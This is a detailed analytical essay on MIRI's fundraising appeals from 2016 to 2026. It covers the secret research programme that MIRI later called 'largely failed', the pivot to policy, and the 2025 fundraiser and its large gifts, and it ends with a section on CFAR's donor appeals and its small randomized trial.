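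Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it had its technical advisers examine five of what MIRI considered its best recent results. It then gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally quite critical" and said MIRI hoped to make its case better in future discussions.

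In September 2016, soon after that criticism, MIRI asked the public for $750,000, with higher targets of $1 million and $1.25 million. By the deadline at the end of October, 251 donors had given $589,248. Gifts in November and December made up the difference. In the appeal, Soares named a "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020" as a long-range benchmark, which he called very ambitious. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner that has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it reasons about. A naturalized version would be part of that world, as any real machine must be. Soares considered logical induction a promising step. This new method, by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, gives sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

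Gregory Lewis, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in the comments that even experts apparently could not see the value of MIRI's work without long discussions with MIRI, and that this hardly justified asking for over a million dollars more. He had bet Carl Shulman, another forum member, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's published work would not be more favourable. Lewis lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

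MIRI took in $2,285,200 in 2016, up 44 percent from the year before. Because this was more than $2 million, California law now required an independent audit, which the Singularity Institute had not had in 2012.

MIRI's main self-criticism for 2016 was that staff had spent too much time drafting papers and proposals. Soares counted this among the year's chief errors, and had first admitted it in October 2016 while answering readers' questions as part of the fundraiser. MIRI planned to spend less time on papers in 2017, which meant outsiders would have less to read.

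### A new programme, mostly out of sight

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) announced a change of direction. Senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might arrive sooner than they had expected, so they planned to explore new lines of research, which they called "very preliminary and exploratory". They planned to keep this work private "at least through late 2017" because they could not tell whether it might also help people build AGI faster. In the autumn they would decide how much to invest in it and what to make public.

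In the same post, Soares published his 2017 predictions for public research only. He expected less from it than in the previous two years, partly because MIRI was putting fewer hours into it. The programme that mattered most to MIRI's leaders therefore had no published forecast from the start, so nobody could later compare its results with one.

MIRI (2017) asked for money for this programme in December. It planned to hire about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, and to raise its spending from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. Its fundraising targets were $625,000 to pay for growth in 2018, $850,000 for the full two-year plan, and $1.25 million to hire about twice as fast. In a footnote, MIRI warned donors that experimenting means "most things tried don't work" and that they should not expect immediate success.

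The targets depended heavily on how much MIRI wanted in reserve. Without further donations, it expected to begin 2019 with nine months of spending in reserve, and it wanted eighteen. At $3.5 million a year, the missing nine months come to about $2.6 million. MIRI assumed that a third of its donations before 2019 would arrive during the fundraiser, and a third of $2.6 million is about $875,000, close to the second target. In earlier years MIRI had based its targets on twelve months of reserves, which would have given about $290,000, so most of the target came from the change to eighteen. MIRI disclosed the change in another footnote and explained, reasonably, that a larger organization needed more months of reserves.

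Donors passed all three targets, and MIRI later put the total at $2.5 million. Cryptocurrency holders, whose wealth had risen sharply, gave much of the extra money. MIRI had told its long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to fund other projects, though it said it knew of none it valued more highly.

### What the new research was

MIRI described the programme at length in its *2018 Update* on November 22, 2018. Several staff members wrote it in Soares's voice, using the first person, and he endorsed it.

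Most modern AI comes from gradient descent, a method that adjusts the numbers inside a program a little at a time to improve its answers. Nobody designs the finished program piece by piece, so even its makers have trouble explaining how it reaches an answer. MIRI expected an AGI made this way to be too opaque to make safe. Its researchers wanted to find another general method for building capable systems, one that would let developers understand them from the beginning. They also wanted to find parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and to explore some of the deeper safety problems in software. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians.

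Soares called the aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He wrote that at ten he had been confused about infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. By twenty he was not, because later mathematicians had worked out clear concepts that he could learn. He thought people were still confused about concepts such as "optimization", and would need clearer ones before they could point a powerful AI at the right goal.

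Such work is difficult to fund because confusion is hard to measure. Soares conceded this, guessing that most outsiders would find the research of academic interest only. He wrote that for the time being its value had to be judged mainly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. He was still hopeful, writing, "None of us expect this research to die soon", and some at MIRI hoped it might offer a way to approach the whole list of basic problems in AI safety.

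This was MIRI's most hopeful public description of the programme in these years, and the post was mainly a recruiting pitch. It ended with a long section on how to apply for a job, in which Soares called MIRI a focal point of "one of those rare scientifically exciting points in history". Donors were a secondary audience, though MIRI opened its fundraiser within the week.

### Nondisclosed by default

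In the same post, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. The policy had no end date and made the temporary arrangement of 2017 the general rule.

Soares gave several reasons. He said that MIRI was in a hurry and that explaining its work to outsiders took time from doing it. He also said its ideas were still too muddled to help many people. He compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were far less useful to other scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.

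Another danger was that a better theory of safe AI would help people build unsafe AI. Soares compared MIRI's research to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors but does not make computers faster, so publishing it can do no harm of this kind. Probability theory became a foundation of modern machine learning, though nobody could have foreseen this when mathematicians developed it. MIRI could not tell which of the two its results would resemble. Researchers who worried about this had begun to "flinch away" from new ideas before checking whether those ideas were safe to share. They reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that their ideas would stay private.

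The retreats are the closest thing to evidence in this argument, though they rest on what researchers said about their own thinking. Soares said that he was explaining his beliefs, not offering an argument that should convince every rational person. One of the benefits he named conflicts with donors' interests. He wanted MIRI's researchers to be free of "pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences", but donors who cannot follow the mathematics depend on that pressure, because it gives those who can something to criticize.

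He also acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, get feedback and help other researchers. Raising money would be harder too, since prospective donors would struggle to judge whether the work deserved support. He expected MIRI to face most of these drawbacks in full, and said they were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier. Money had since become less of a constraint, which was one reason MIRI was now less open about its research.

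After November 2018, donors could still check MIRI's hiring against its targets. MIRI had promised about ten new research staff in two years. *2018 in review* (2019) lowered the most likely figure to between six and eight by the end of 2019. By December 2019, MIRI had added eight, and a ninth was due to start in February.

MIRI also underestimated its spending. In December 2017 it expected to spend $3.5 million in 2019. A year later it raised the estimate to $4.8 million, and it eventually spent about $6 million, while hiring slightly fewer people than planned. MIRI said some of the early growth came from recruiting more widely, which the windfall of 2017 had made possible.

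Donors could also read what MIRI chose to publish. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gave forecasts for topics such as decision theory and how a system can model a world larger than itself. Garrabrant had taken over these yearly forecasts from Soares. In 2019 MIRI researchers helped write "Risks from Learned Optimization", on the danger that a system trained for one goal comes to pursue another. But MIRI told readers that its public work was not representative of the whole, so a donor who admired the papers might have been paying mostly for other work.

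Donors had no papers, code, grades or milestones by which to judge the new programme. They could not tell whether it had produced any results, whether those results were as good as Soares had hoped, or whether MIRI was taking longer than a competent team should. When MIRI wrote in its review of 2018 that research had "continued apace" in "a great year", outsiders could not check the claim.

### Three appeals and a shrinking response

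The first fundraiser under the new policy went well. MIRI wanted to raise as much in 2018 as it would spend in 2019, and had already received about $4.3 million (MIRI 2018). It needed another $500,000 to reach $4.8 million, its best guess at 2019 spending, or $1.2 million to reach the top of its estimated range. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reports that 348 donors gave $951,817. During the drive MIRI also published *2017 in review* (2018), which called 2017 "a big transitional year" and MIRI's best so far for fundraising.

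In December 2019, MIRI (2019) asked for $1 million. It planned to spend about $6.8 million in 2020 and to hire around ten more researchers by the end of 2021. Soares described the private research only in general terms. He said progress had been "slower than expected", but he had a sense of "steady progress" because he felt less confused each week than the week before. As an example, he described the kind of moment when researchers notice that order theory, the mathematics of ranking things, is the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He admitted that he was disappointed by how long this groundwork had taken and had expected exciting results sooner. He now expected them "reasonably soon" and thought MIRI was "on a productive track".

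Donors could not verify either the disappointing news or the reassurance they were given. Soares probably believed what he wrote, since he had said much the same about confusion in 2018, when he was looking for engineers. But he did not tie his forecast to a date or a particular result, so a reader a year later could not have said whether "reasonably soon" had passed.

| Fundraiser | Targets | Raised |
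|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $250,000, $500,000, $1.5 million, $3 million, $6 million | $631,957 |
| Autumn 2016 | $750,000, $1 million, $1.25 million | $589,248 |
| December 2017 | $625,000, $850,000, $1.25 million | about $2.5 million |
| Winter 2018 | $500,000, $1.2 million | $951,817 |
| December 2019 | $1 million | $601,120 |

The 2019 drive raised $601,120, about 60 percent of its target. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* listed eight possible reasons without claiming to know how much each had mattered. Cryptocurrency prices were down from 2017, American tax law had changed, and no donor had given more than $100,000. MIRI also suggested that some donors thought it had grown large enough that extra money would do less good. Another possible reason was its nondisclosure policy. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI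 with other charities, and an outside review of the field had made the same complaint.

The policy cannot fully explain the drop, because donors already knew about it when they gave $951,817 the year before. The size of the drop is also weak evidence of how many people had lost faith, since one to four large donors strongly affected the total in any year. Still, Soares had predicted that the policy would hurt fundraising, and some donors now confirmed that it had.

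The $400,000 shortfall made little difference to MIRI. It began 2020 with reserves of 1.2 to 1.4 years, compared with the 1.25 to 1.5 years it had expected with the full $1 million, and it went ahead with most of its plans for growth.

Four months later, MIRI (2020) announced the largest grant in its history, $7,703,750 over two years from Open Philanthropy, almost 13 times what the December fundraiser had raised. With the rest of an earlier grant, this gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, or about 60 percent of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. MIRI said it was now in "an unexpectedly good position to grow", and referred readers to the 2018 strategy update and the 2019 appeal for its plans.

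### "Largely failed"

MIRI (2020) gave up the plan in a strategy update that December. Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about "has, at this point, largely failed". Some of the staff who had worked on the project were leaving MIRI, some were trying to rescue parts of the project, and others were moving to new experiments.

| Date and kind of text | Money sought | How MIRI described the 2017 programme |
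|---|---|---|
| April 2017, strategy update | None | "very preliminary and exploratory" |
| December 2017, fundraiser | Up to $1.25 million | "most things tried don't work" |
| November 2018, strategy update | None, but a fundraiser opened within a week | "none of us expect this research to die soon" |
| December 2019, fundraiser | $1 million | "slower than expected, but I have a sense of steady progress" |
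| December 2020, strategy update | No formal fundraiser | "largely failed" |

Soares said the project had failed in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not describe a failed experiment or a disproved theorem. He had also measured progress by his own state of mind, specifically by how much less confused he felt.

He was unsure of the cause and named three candidates: mistakes in how MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the theory behind it. Each had different implications for donors. If MIRI had managed the project badly, its leaders might manage the next one badly too. If the subject was extremely difficult, nobody was at fault, but others would have a reason not to repeat the attempt. Flaws in the theory would cast doubt on MIRI's judgment in choosing this research over everything else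 in the field. Soares still had some hope for the theory. Outsiders could not help decide among the three because they had not seen the work.

Soares said that he and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because they thought the research was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. This worry, which helped end the programme, had also helped start it in 2017, when shorter forecasts for AGI were one of MIRI's reasons for changing its priorities. MIRI remained pessimistic about everyone else's work and told readers that its next projects were unlikely to resemble the research then popular elsewhere.

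MIRI summarized its statement from a year earlier fairly but incompletely. It repeated that it had reported "steady progress" and disappointment at the concrete results. It left out that Soares had expected exciting results reasonably soon, and it did not mention the fully naturalized AIXI he had hoped to have by 2020, a benchmark from the older, public line of research. That research continued, and MIRI pointed to two new public frameworks from 2020: Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one has considered.

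### Did secure money allow the admission?

Money may explain why MIRI admitted failure when it did. In December 2019, MIRI was asking the public for $1 million, and its director thought the research was on a productive track. In December 2020, he thought the project had largely failed, and MIRI made no specific request for money. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy had committed enough to cover between 58 and 73 percent of MIRI's expected 2021 spending, so losing small donors could no longer do MIRI much harm.

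But MIRI had not been short of money before. It had about a year and a half of reserves in November 2018, when it published the most hopeful account of the programme, and well over a year's worth when it wrote the 2019 appeal. If financial security were enough to produce an admission of failure, MIRI might have expressed more doubt in 2018. Its position in 2020 was also somewhat less comfortable than the grant suggests. It listed about $6.4 million in support that year and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million. Open Philanthropy would also have to decide whether to renew its grant, and would surely read the update first.

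The lack of a fundraiser is weaker evidence than it looks. MIRI said it didn't hold one because it had already received strong support and because its research was in transition. The second reason means that the failure was part of why there was no fundraiser. MIRI said it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid, and it is hard to see what it could have asked them to fund before then.

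The other explanation is that Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope during 2020 and said so. This fits the gradual change of tone from excitement in 2018 to disappointment in 2019 to giving up. MIRI also gave a reason for the timing that was unrelated to money. When the pandemic closed its Berkeley office, many of its researchers moved to shared houses in the countryside, where they found that they got feedback faster and changed course more often. MIRI called dropping the 2017 programme the biggest such change.

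MIRI did not say when in 2020 the two men lost hope. If it was in the autumn, they told the public promptly, but if they already had serious doubts in April, MIRI should not have announced its grant by pointing readers to the old plans. Only people inside MIRI could know which, because the research that would have shown the doubts growing was private.

On balance, lost hope explains the timing better than financial security does, since MIRI's money had been fairly secure for three years, while its leaders' opinion of the work had changed. Secure funding probably made the admission easier. MIRI also deserves more credit for the admission because the research was secret. Nobody outside could have discovered that the project was failing, and although departing staff would have raised questions, MIRI could have answered them with something vaguer than "largely failed".

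The plans took a long time to firm up. According to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, MIRI did not run another fundraiser until 2025, and by then it had changed its mission and was raising money mainly for something other than research.

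## MIRI's change of mission and its 2025 fundraiser

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a plan its leaders could believe in. It continued its mathematical research and what remained of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale, and published essays and dialogues on why it expected advanced AI to end in disaster. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive, announced a new plan to prioritise policy and public communication over research.

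Bourgon wrote that alignment research, which Yudkowsky used to call Friendly AI, was "very unlikely" to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that it had made little of the progress it needed, "including at MIRI". Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should not attempt alignment until they had found ways to enhance their own intelligence.

MIRI had also found the public easier to reach than it expected. In March 2023, TIME published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, and for a week it was the most visited page on the magazine's site. At a forum in the US Senate, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked guests including Bourgon how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until researchers understood it far better. Failing that, it wanted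 them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

"Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," Bourgon wrote, but he added that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. In a footnote, he included an objection from a colleague, Lisa Thiergart, who thought research was still what MIRI did best. She wanted MIRI to focus more on making technical arguments to government scientists, regulators and the managers of AI companies than on making philosophical ones to the public. A reader asked how confident MIRI was that a research organization could make a difference in policy. Bourgon pointed readers to MIRI's job listings and did not ask for donations.

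### Two histories of MIRI

Bourgon's post also contained a short history of MIRI, which he divided into phases.

| Years | Main work, as Bourgon described it in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Trying to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality |
| About 2003 to 2006 | The alignment problem, after Yudkowsky concluded that the assumption was wrong |
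| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking |
| 2013 to 2016 | Mathematical research on alignment, and helping the new field outside MIRI to start well |
| 2017 to 2020 | A new, engineering-heavy set of research directions |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for better plans and writing up its views |
| From 2023 | Policy and communications |

In its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI summarized all but the last of these phases in one sentence, saying that its main focus "from 2000 to ~2022" had been technical research on how to build such AI without catastrophe. By Bourgon's account, that is true of about 11 of the 23 years. MIRI spent about three of the others trying to speed up the development of the technology, which it now wants governments to halt, and seven mainly building communities.

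Brevity is a good explanation for the shortened history. Donors did not need to read about seven phases in the second paragraph of an appeal, and MIRI has not hidden the longer version. A history on its "About" page, in a copy from July 2026, still gives the founding goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". MIRI had also summarized its past more carefully a year earlier, when it wrote in a December 2024 status update that technical problems had been its focus for "most" of its history (MIRI, 2024), which only slightly overstates their share.

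Still, what MIRI left out matters. In December 2012, when it was turning toward research, it told donors that it had spent the previous 12 years building a movement. In December 2025, when it had turned toward public persuasion, it told them that it had spent those same 12 years mainly on research. The two accounts cannot both be right. Each time, MIRI described its past as the opposite of its new plan, which made the change of direction look sharper than it was. This was probably unintentional, since people explaining a change naturally stress the contrast. But the 2025 account also omitted evidence that would have been useful to donors. Someone deciding whether MIRI can run a public campaign would learn more from how it ran LessWrong and the Singularity Summit than from its papers on logic.

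MIRI also told donors less in 2025 about why it had given up on research. In January 2024, when it was not asking for money, Bourgon quoted Soares's admission that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". In December 2024, when MIRI welcomed gifts but said it did not urgently need them, it wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In the 2025 appeal it wrote only that it had "pivoted". This fits the idea that organizations are franker when their funding is secure, but three texts are not many, and regular supporters already knew the story. MIRI's "About" page still tells visitors that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency", but its entry for 2020 refers to slow progress "both at MIRI and in the field as a whole" and does not mention that MIRI's own main project had failed.

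### How MIRI arrived at $6 million

MIRI canceled a fundraiser planned for 2024 because it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, which was its target. It had spent less than planned, and its reserves, mostly stocks and bonds, had done well. Few organizations in this field have told donors that they don't need the money yet. MIRI still invited gifts as a sign of whether donors would support its new strategy, and warned that if money was hard to find it would have to "drastically change our plans".

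In 2025 MIRI spent about $7.1 million, slightly more than the $6.5 million to $7 million it had forecast, and expected to finish the year with $10 million in reserves. Its fundraising target of $6 million would bring reserves to $16 million, returning them to where they had stood a year earlier. That would cover two years at $8 million a year, the median of its budget projections for 2026. Planned growth accounted for $1.8 million of the target, since covering two years at the 2025 spending level would have required raising only $4.2 million. MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million, which would bring reserves to two years of spending at $10 million a year, near the top of its projections.

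About $3.2 million of the median budget was for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research category now covered a small amount of alignment research and most of the work of MIRI's governance team, which studies how governments could monitor AI chips and enforce a halt. A long-time donor who saw only the headings could have overestimated how much of the old work continued, though MIRI explained the categories in a footnote.

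Donors had to supply $4.4 million of the $6 million. The other $1.6 million was a one-to-one matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Someone who worked part time for the fund told donors that any unmatched money would go back to Tallinn. The same person guessed that if MIRI had never asked for a match, the fund would have given it less, "but not a lot less". The fund rewards applicants who ask for matches, partly because matching lets it rely on other donors' judgment. By that estimate, MIRI risked money it could mostly have had without conditions in return for a somewhat larger sum and a stronger case to donors.

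### What MIRI offered as evidence

Most of the evidence in the appeal concerned *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares had published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI reported that the book had reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list and had appeared on lists of the year's best books from Audible and The New Yorker. It also reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than any income from it.

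Donors could check the book's sales rank, but the other evidence was weaker. "Millions" had viewed interviews with the authors, but view counts don't show whether people watched to the end or changed their minds. Several members of Congress, whom MIRI did not name, had told it that the book had influenced their thinking. Staff found that friends and strangers knew more about the danger than before and took it more seriously, though people who talk to MIRI's staff are not a random sample. MIRI also could not separate the book's effect from everything else drawing attention to AI. In its own history, MIRI credits ChatGPT with starting the wider discussion of extinction in 2023.

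MIRI qualified most of these claims as it made them. It noted that some journalists had dismissed the book, that media coverage was not the goal, and that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It said meetings with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier, but that it "remains to be seen how much this translates into action". The 2011 appeal was much less cautious, calling the minicamp "wildly successful". MIRI also hoped to hire someone to measure which kinds of message work, which may mean that nobody was doing that job yet.

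In January 2024, Bourgon had called policy efforts very unlikely to save humanity. MIRI did not repeat that qualification in its 2025 appeal. It told donors that the situation was "not hopeless" and that humanity could still "hit the brakes", but did not estimate how likely that was. MIRI was describing the same work more hopefully, as one would expect if fundraising encouraged exaggeration. But it had published a bestseller in the meantime and may have had better reasons for hope. It was also open about how bad it thought things were, writing twice that the default outcome was lethal.

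### Questions about the unpublished work

One potential donor asked in the comments for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. The commenter understood that MIRI had kept most of its work private for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, but thought that this, while it might suit large private donors, was a poor way to raise money from the public. The commenter suggested that for projects MIRI could not describe, it could still give the general type, the hours spent, whether the work was still running and any effects it could point to. Donors had complained about the same lack of information after the 2019 fundraiser.

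A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that people overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for safety reasons, and that secrecy was not why it published no full list. MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one. Some donors were happy to fund that, but others wanted to fund a specific, known product, and the employee thought those donors should indeed give MIRI less.

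The answer is candid and includes advice that some readers give elsewhere. But as the commenter pointed out, it does not meet the request. The commenter asked which projects had been great successes and how MIRI could tell, which failures had been reasonable bets, and what MIRI had spent on each. A donor who accepts that most experiments fail still needs to know how often MIRI's have succeeded. Other charities with changeable plans answer such questions.

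The employee then assessed three projects, calling the older mathematical research and the book each a "slam dunk". The third, a large research push that the employee dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced "essentially nothing". This was probably the programme that MIRI began in 2017, in which case the verdict is harsher than Soares's "largely failed". The employee gave it while MIRI was asking for money, but only after a second round of questions, and without hours, costs or a description of the work. The employee also said that MIRI's estimates of a project's chances had proved fairly well calibrated. Nobody outside MIRI could test this, because in 2017 it had stopped publishing forecasts for most of its research.

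### The best result in MIRI's history?

The fundraiser started slowly. Partway through December, a donor calculated that MIRI had raised only about $273,000 before matching, and called the likely loss of more than a million dollars in matching money borderline catastrophic. But MIRI received 71 percent of the donations on or after December 25, including $582,427 on the last day.

MIRI reported in a June 2026 retrospective that about 350 donors had given $1,802,437. The full match brought the total to $3,402,437, or 56.7 percent of the target. MIRI called this "the strongest fundraising outcome in MIRI's history". The other obvious candidate is the December 2017 fundraiser, whose results MIRI reported in *fundraising success* (2018).

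| | December 2017 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $625,000, $850,000, $1.25 million | $6 million |
| Given by donors | $2,204,625 | $1,802,437 |
| Large matching grant | $300,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Total | $2,504,625 | $3,402,437 |
| Number of donors | 358 | about 350 |

The claim of a record holds only if the matching money counts. The 2025 drive raised about $900,000 more than the 2017 drive with the match included, but about $400,000 less without it. MIRI was consistent, since MIRI (2017) had also included its match in the total, and in 2026 it listed the match and the other donations side by side. Inflation further weakens the record, because American consumer prices rose by roughly 30 percent between the two drives. The 2017 total is about $3.3 million in 2025 dollars, almost level with the 2025 total.

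In MIRI's favour, 2017 was an unusual year. Cryptocurrency made up two thirds of the money raised, and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970 near the end. Without his gift, donors would have given less in 2017 than in 2025. MIRI mentioned in its retrospective that cryptocurrency prices had been falling for much of the last quarter of 2025, which may have meant fewer large gifts.

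The number of donors is more surprising than the total raised. MIRI had 358 donors in 2017, 348 in 2018 and about 350 in 2025, after a bestselling book and interviews that millions of people had viewed. Of the 2025 donors, 195 were new, and they gave 38 percent of the money. MIRI had therefore replaced many of the donors who drifted away during its six years without a fundraiser, but had not increased their number. This suggests that very few of the people who heard its message in 2025 donated. It doesn't show that the book failed, because the book was meant to win support for a halt to AI development, not to raise money.

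MIRI attributed the $1.8 million to "small donors", but they were small only compared with foundations. The average gift was about $5,100, and about 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more. In MIRI's published breakdown for 2017, the 42 donors who gave between $5,000 and $50,000 contributed more than five times as much as the 75 who gave between $500 and $5,000. If 2025 was even roughly similar, most of the money came from a few dozen people.

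The match could supply at most $1.6 million, so donors had to give $4.4 million for MIRI to reach its target, and they gave 41 percent of that. MIRI had told them that the drive would be "especially important for informing our future plans", but it had not decided in advance what result would count as weak support. Afterwards it called the response "very encouraging". Thanking donors was also a kind of fundraising, since MIRI might want to ask them again. Need does not explain the cheerful tone, because by June 2026 MIRI had more money than it had asked for.

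### Two large gifts and what followed

MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest of its target. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete it, and soon after, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together they gave about seven times as much as the 350 donors did in December.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| About 350 donors, December 2025 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (match) | $1.6 million |
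| Anonymous donor, early 2026 | $2.9 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz, early 2026 | $10 million |
| Total | $16.3 million |

MIRI wrote that it had "roughly tripled" its reserves. These gifts and the $10 million it had expected to hold add up to about $26 million before any spending in 2026, which is closer to two and a half times the expected amount. At a spending rate of $8 million a year, that would last more than three years.

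Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the few large funders the whole field depends on, supplied about 70 percent of the new money. MIRI had changed its mission, staff and audience since 2020, but it still relied on a few rich supporters. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $5.4 million from Buterin over the years, far more than any fundraiser has brought in. In December 2024 MIRI had wondered whether a simpler message would make it easier to raise money. It raised the money, but little of it came from the public appeal, and the result might have been very different if one or two people had decided otherwise.

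In its fundraising appeal, MIRI had said that in 2026 it would produce less new content, give more help to others who were raising the alarm, and try to respond faster to the news. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a news and commentary service that its staff publish seven days a week. The service fits the aim of responding faster much better than the aim of producing less. MIRI had also promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary made by others, which sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days. It reported six new papers from its governance team and many media appearances, including a debate that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson closed by endorsing a treaty to ban superintelligence. As evidence that any of this work had changed minds, MIRI cited a survey of people's views before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard, but gave no figures.

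The book's first anniversary came in September. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) offered readers 1,000 free electronic copies in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post with the same main title as the book. They could now also name a politician, Representative Brad Sherman, who had held up the book in Congress in January. That is better evidence than the unnamed members of Congress in the appeal, though holding up a book shows much less commitment than voting for a treaty.

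In November MIRI and the creative agency Don't Panic launched an advertising campaign about the risk of extinction, with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the spending but doubted that the advertisement would persuade anyone new to the subject, because it did not define superintelligence or explain why one might kill people. Viewers would have to visit a website to find the argument. Another user thought the advertisement was fine because many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea. MIRI could settle this disagreement by testing the advertisement on people who have never heard of the idea, which is the kind of work it had wanted to hire someone to do.

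The newest posts on MIRI's updates page in early November 2026 did not include a fundraiser. MIRI may still open one this year, since its 2018 drive began in late November and its 2019 and 2025 drives began in December. But under the formula it used to set its 2025 target, MIRI has no reason to hold one this year unless its plans have grown. If it spends $8 million in 2026, it will end the year with about $18 million, enough for two years at $9 million a year.

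## CFAR and Lightcone: appeals that discuss their own failures

In December 2025, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) asked for money with a long account of what it had done wrong, while MIRI passed quickly over the failure of its research. CFAR had taken over courses in clear thinking from MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, when the institute turned to research. According to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012. Its main product was a workshop of about four days, where instructors taught techniques for catching errors in one's own reasoning. In one technique, double crux, two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds if it turned out to be false.

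CFAR's case for donations depended on what participants did after its programmes. *Why CFAR?* (Salamon, December 2013) asked for $150,000 in donations, which other donors would match. Salamon wrote that CFAR wanted to create people with the competence, accurate beliefs and desire to do good needed to solve important problems, "whatever the important problems turn out to be". AI was one possible problem among many. Her most direct argument about AI was for a free summer programme for teenagers with exceptional mathematical talent. If AI did become dangerous, she argued, at least one key figure in its development might well have been such a teenager, and the programme might reach them early. Yudkowsky added in the comments that CFAR offered a general bonus on "paths unseen in advance" if MIRI's own work failed, or succeeded but was not enough.

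This reasoning depends on a long chain of steps: the workshops have to improve people's thinking, better thinkers have to choose better problems, and their work on those problems has to succeed. The goal was also so broad that almost anything an alumnus achieved could count in its favour. One reader asked for specific cases in which the training had led someone to do more good. Another thought the workshops were more valuable as a way to develop and test training than for what they currently taught.

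### A small trial

In the summer of 2012, CFAR ran a controlled experiment on its minicamp, the short course it had inherited from the Singularity Institute. It admitted 15 applicants at random and kept 17 others as a control group. A year after the trial, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen. Salamon reported this to donors in the appeal, warned that a study this small could have detected only very large effects, and promised to publish the details and to run another trial soon if money allowed.

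One commenter wrote that they had felt CFAR "gets it" because it ran the trial at all, but they were disappointed that it seemed to report the result and then ignore it. They asked whether any evidence could persuade CFAR to close. CFAR replied that the trial had asked a few people many questions to find ideas worth testing properly. Staff had expected mostly negative results and thought that any positive ones would probably be flukes. This is a sensible way to run a pilot study, but it means that no result could have counted much against CFAR.

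The fundraiser reached its target. One commenter gave $40,000, more than a quarter of the sum. Another gave $100, "in large part because of the detailed writeup" and because so many other commenters were announcing their gifts.

### Donors who wait

A year later CFAR tried to raise $120,000, again with a match. On January 27, 2015, Salamon (2015) wrote in *CFAR fundraiser far from filled; 4 days remaining* that CFAR had only about a third of the money. With under four hours to go it had $100,800. The final total was $119,269, so about two thirds of the money came in during the last four days. Some of the money was in monthly pledges, which CFAR counted at their full value for the year.

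CFAR's donors regularly gave late in its fundraising drives. One December, a supporter who had been to several workshops noticed that eight people had given $2,523 toward a first target of $250,000, though 30 percent of the time had passed. The supporter suggested two reasons. Donors may fear that the drive will fail, in which case their money would do little good and they could not get it back. Or they may hope that others will fill the gap, leaving them free to give elsewhere. Each donor gains by waiting for more information, but if they all wait, there is no information until the end. In 2025, MIRI's donors also gave late.

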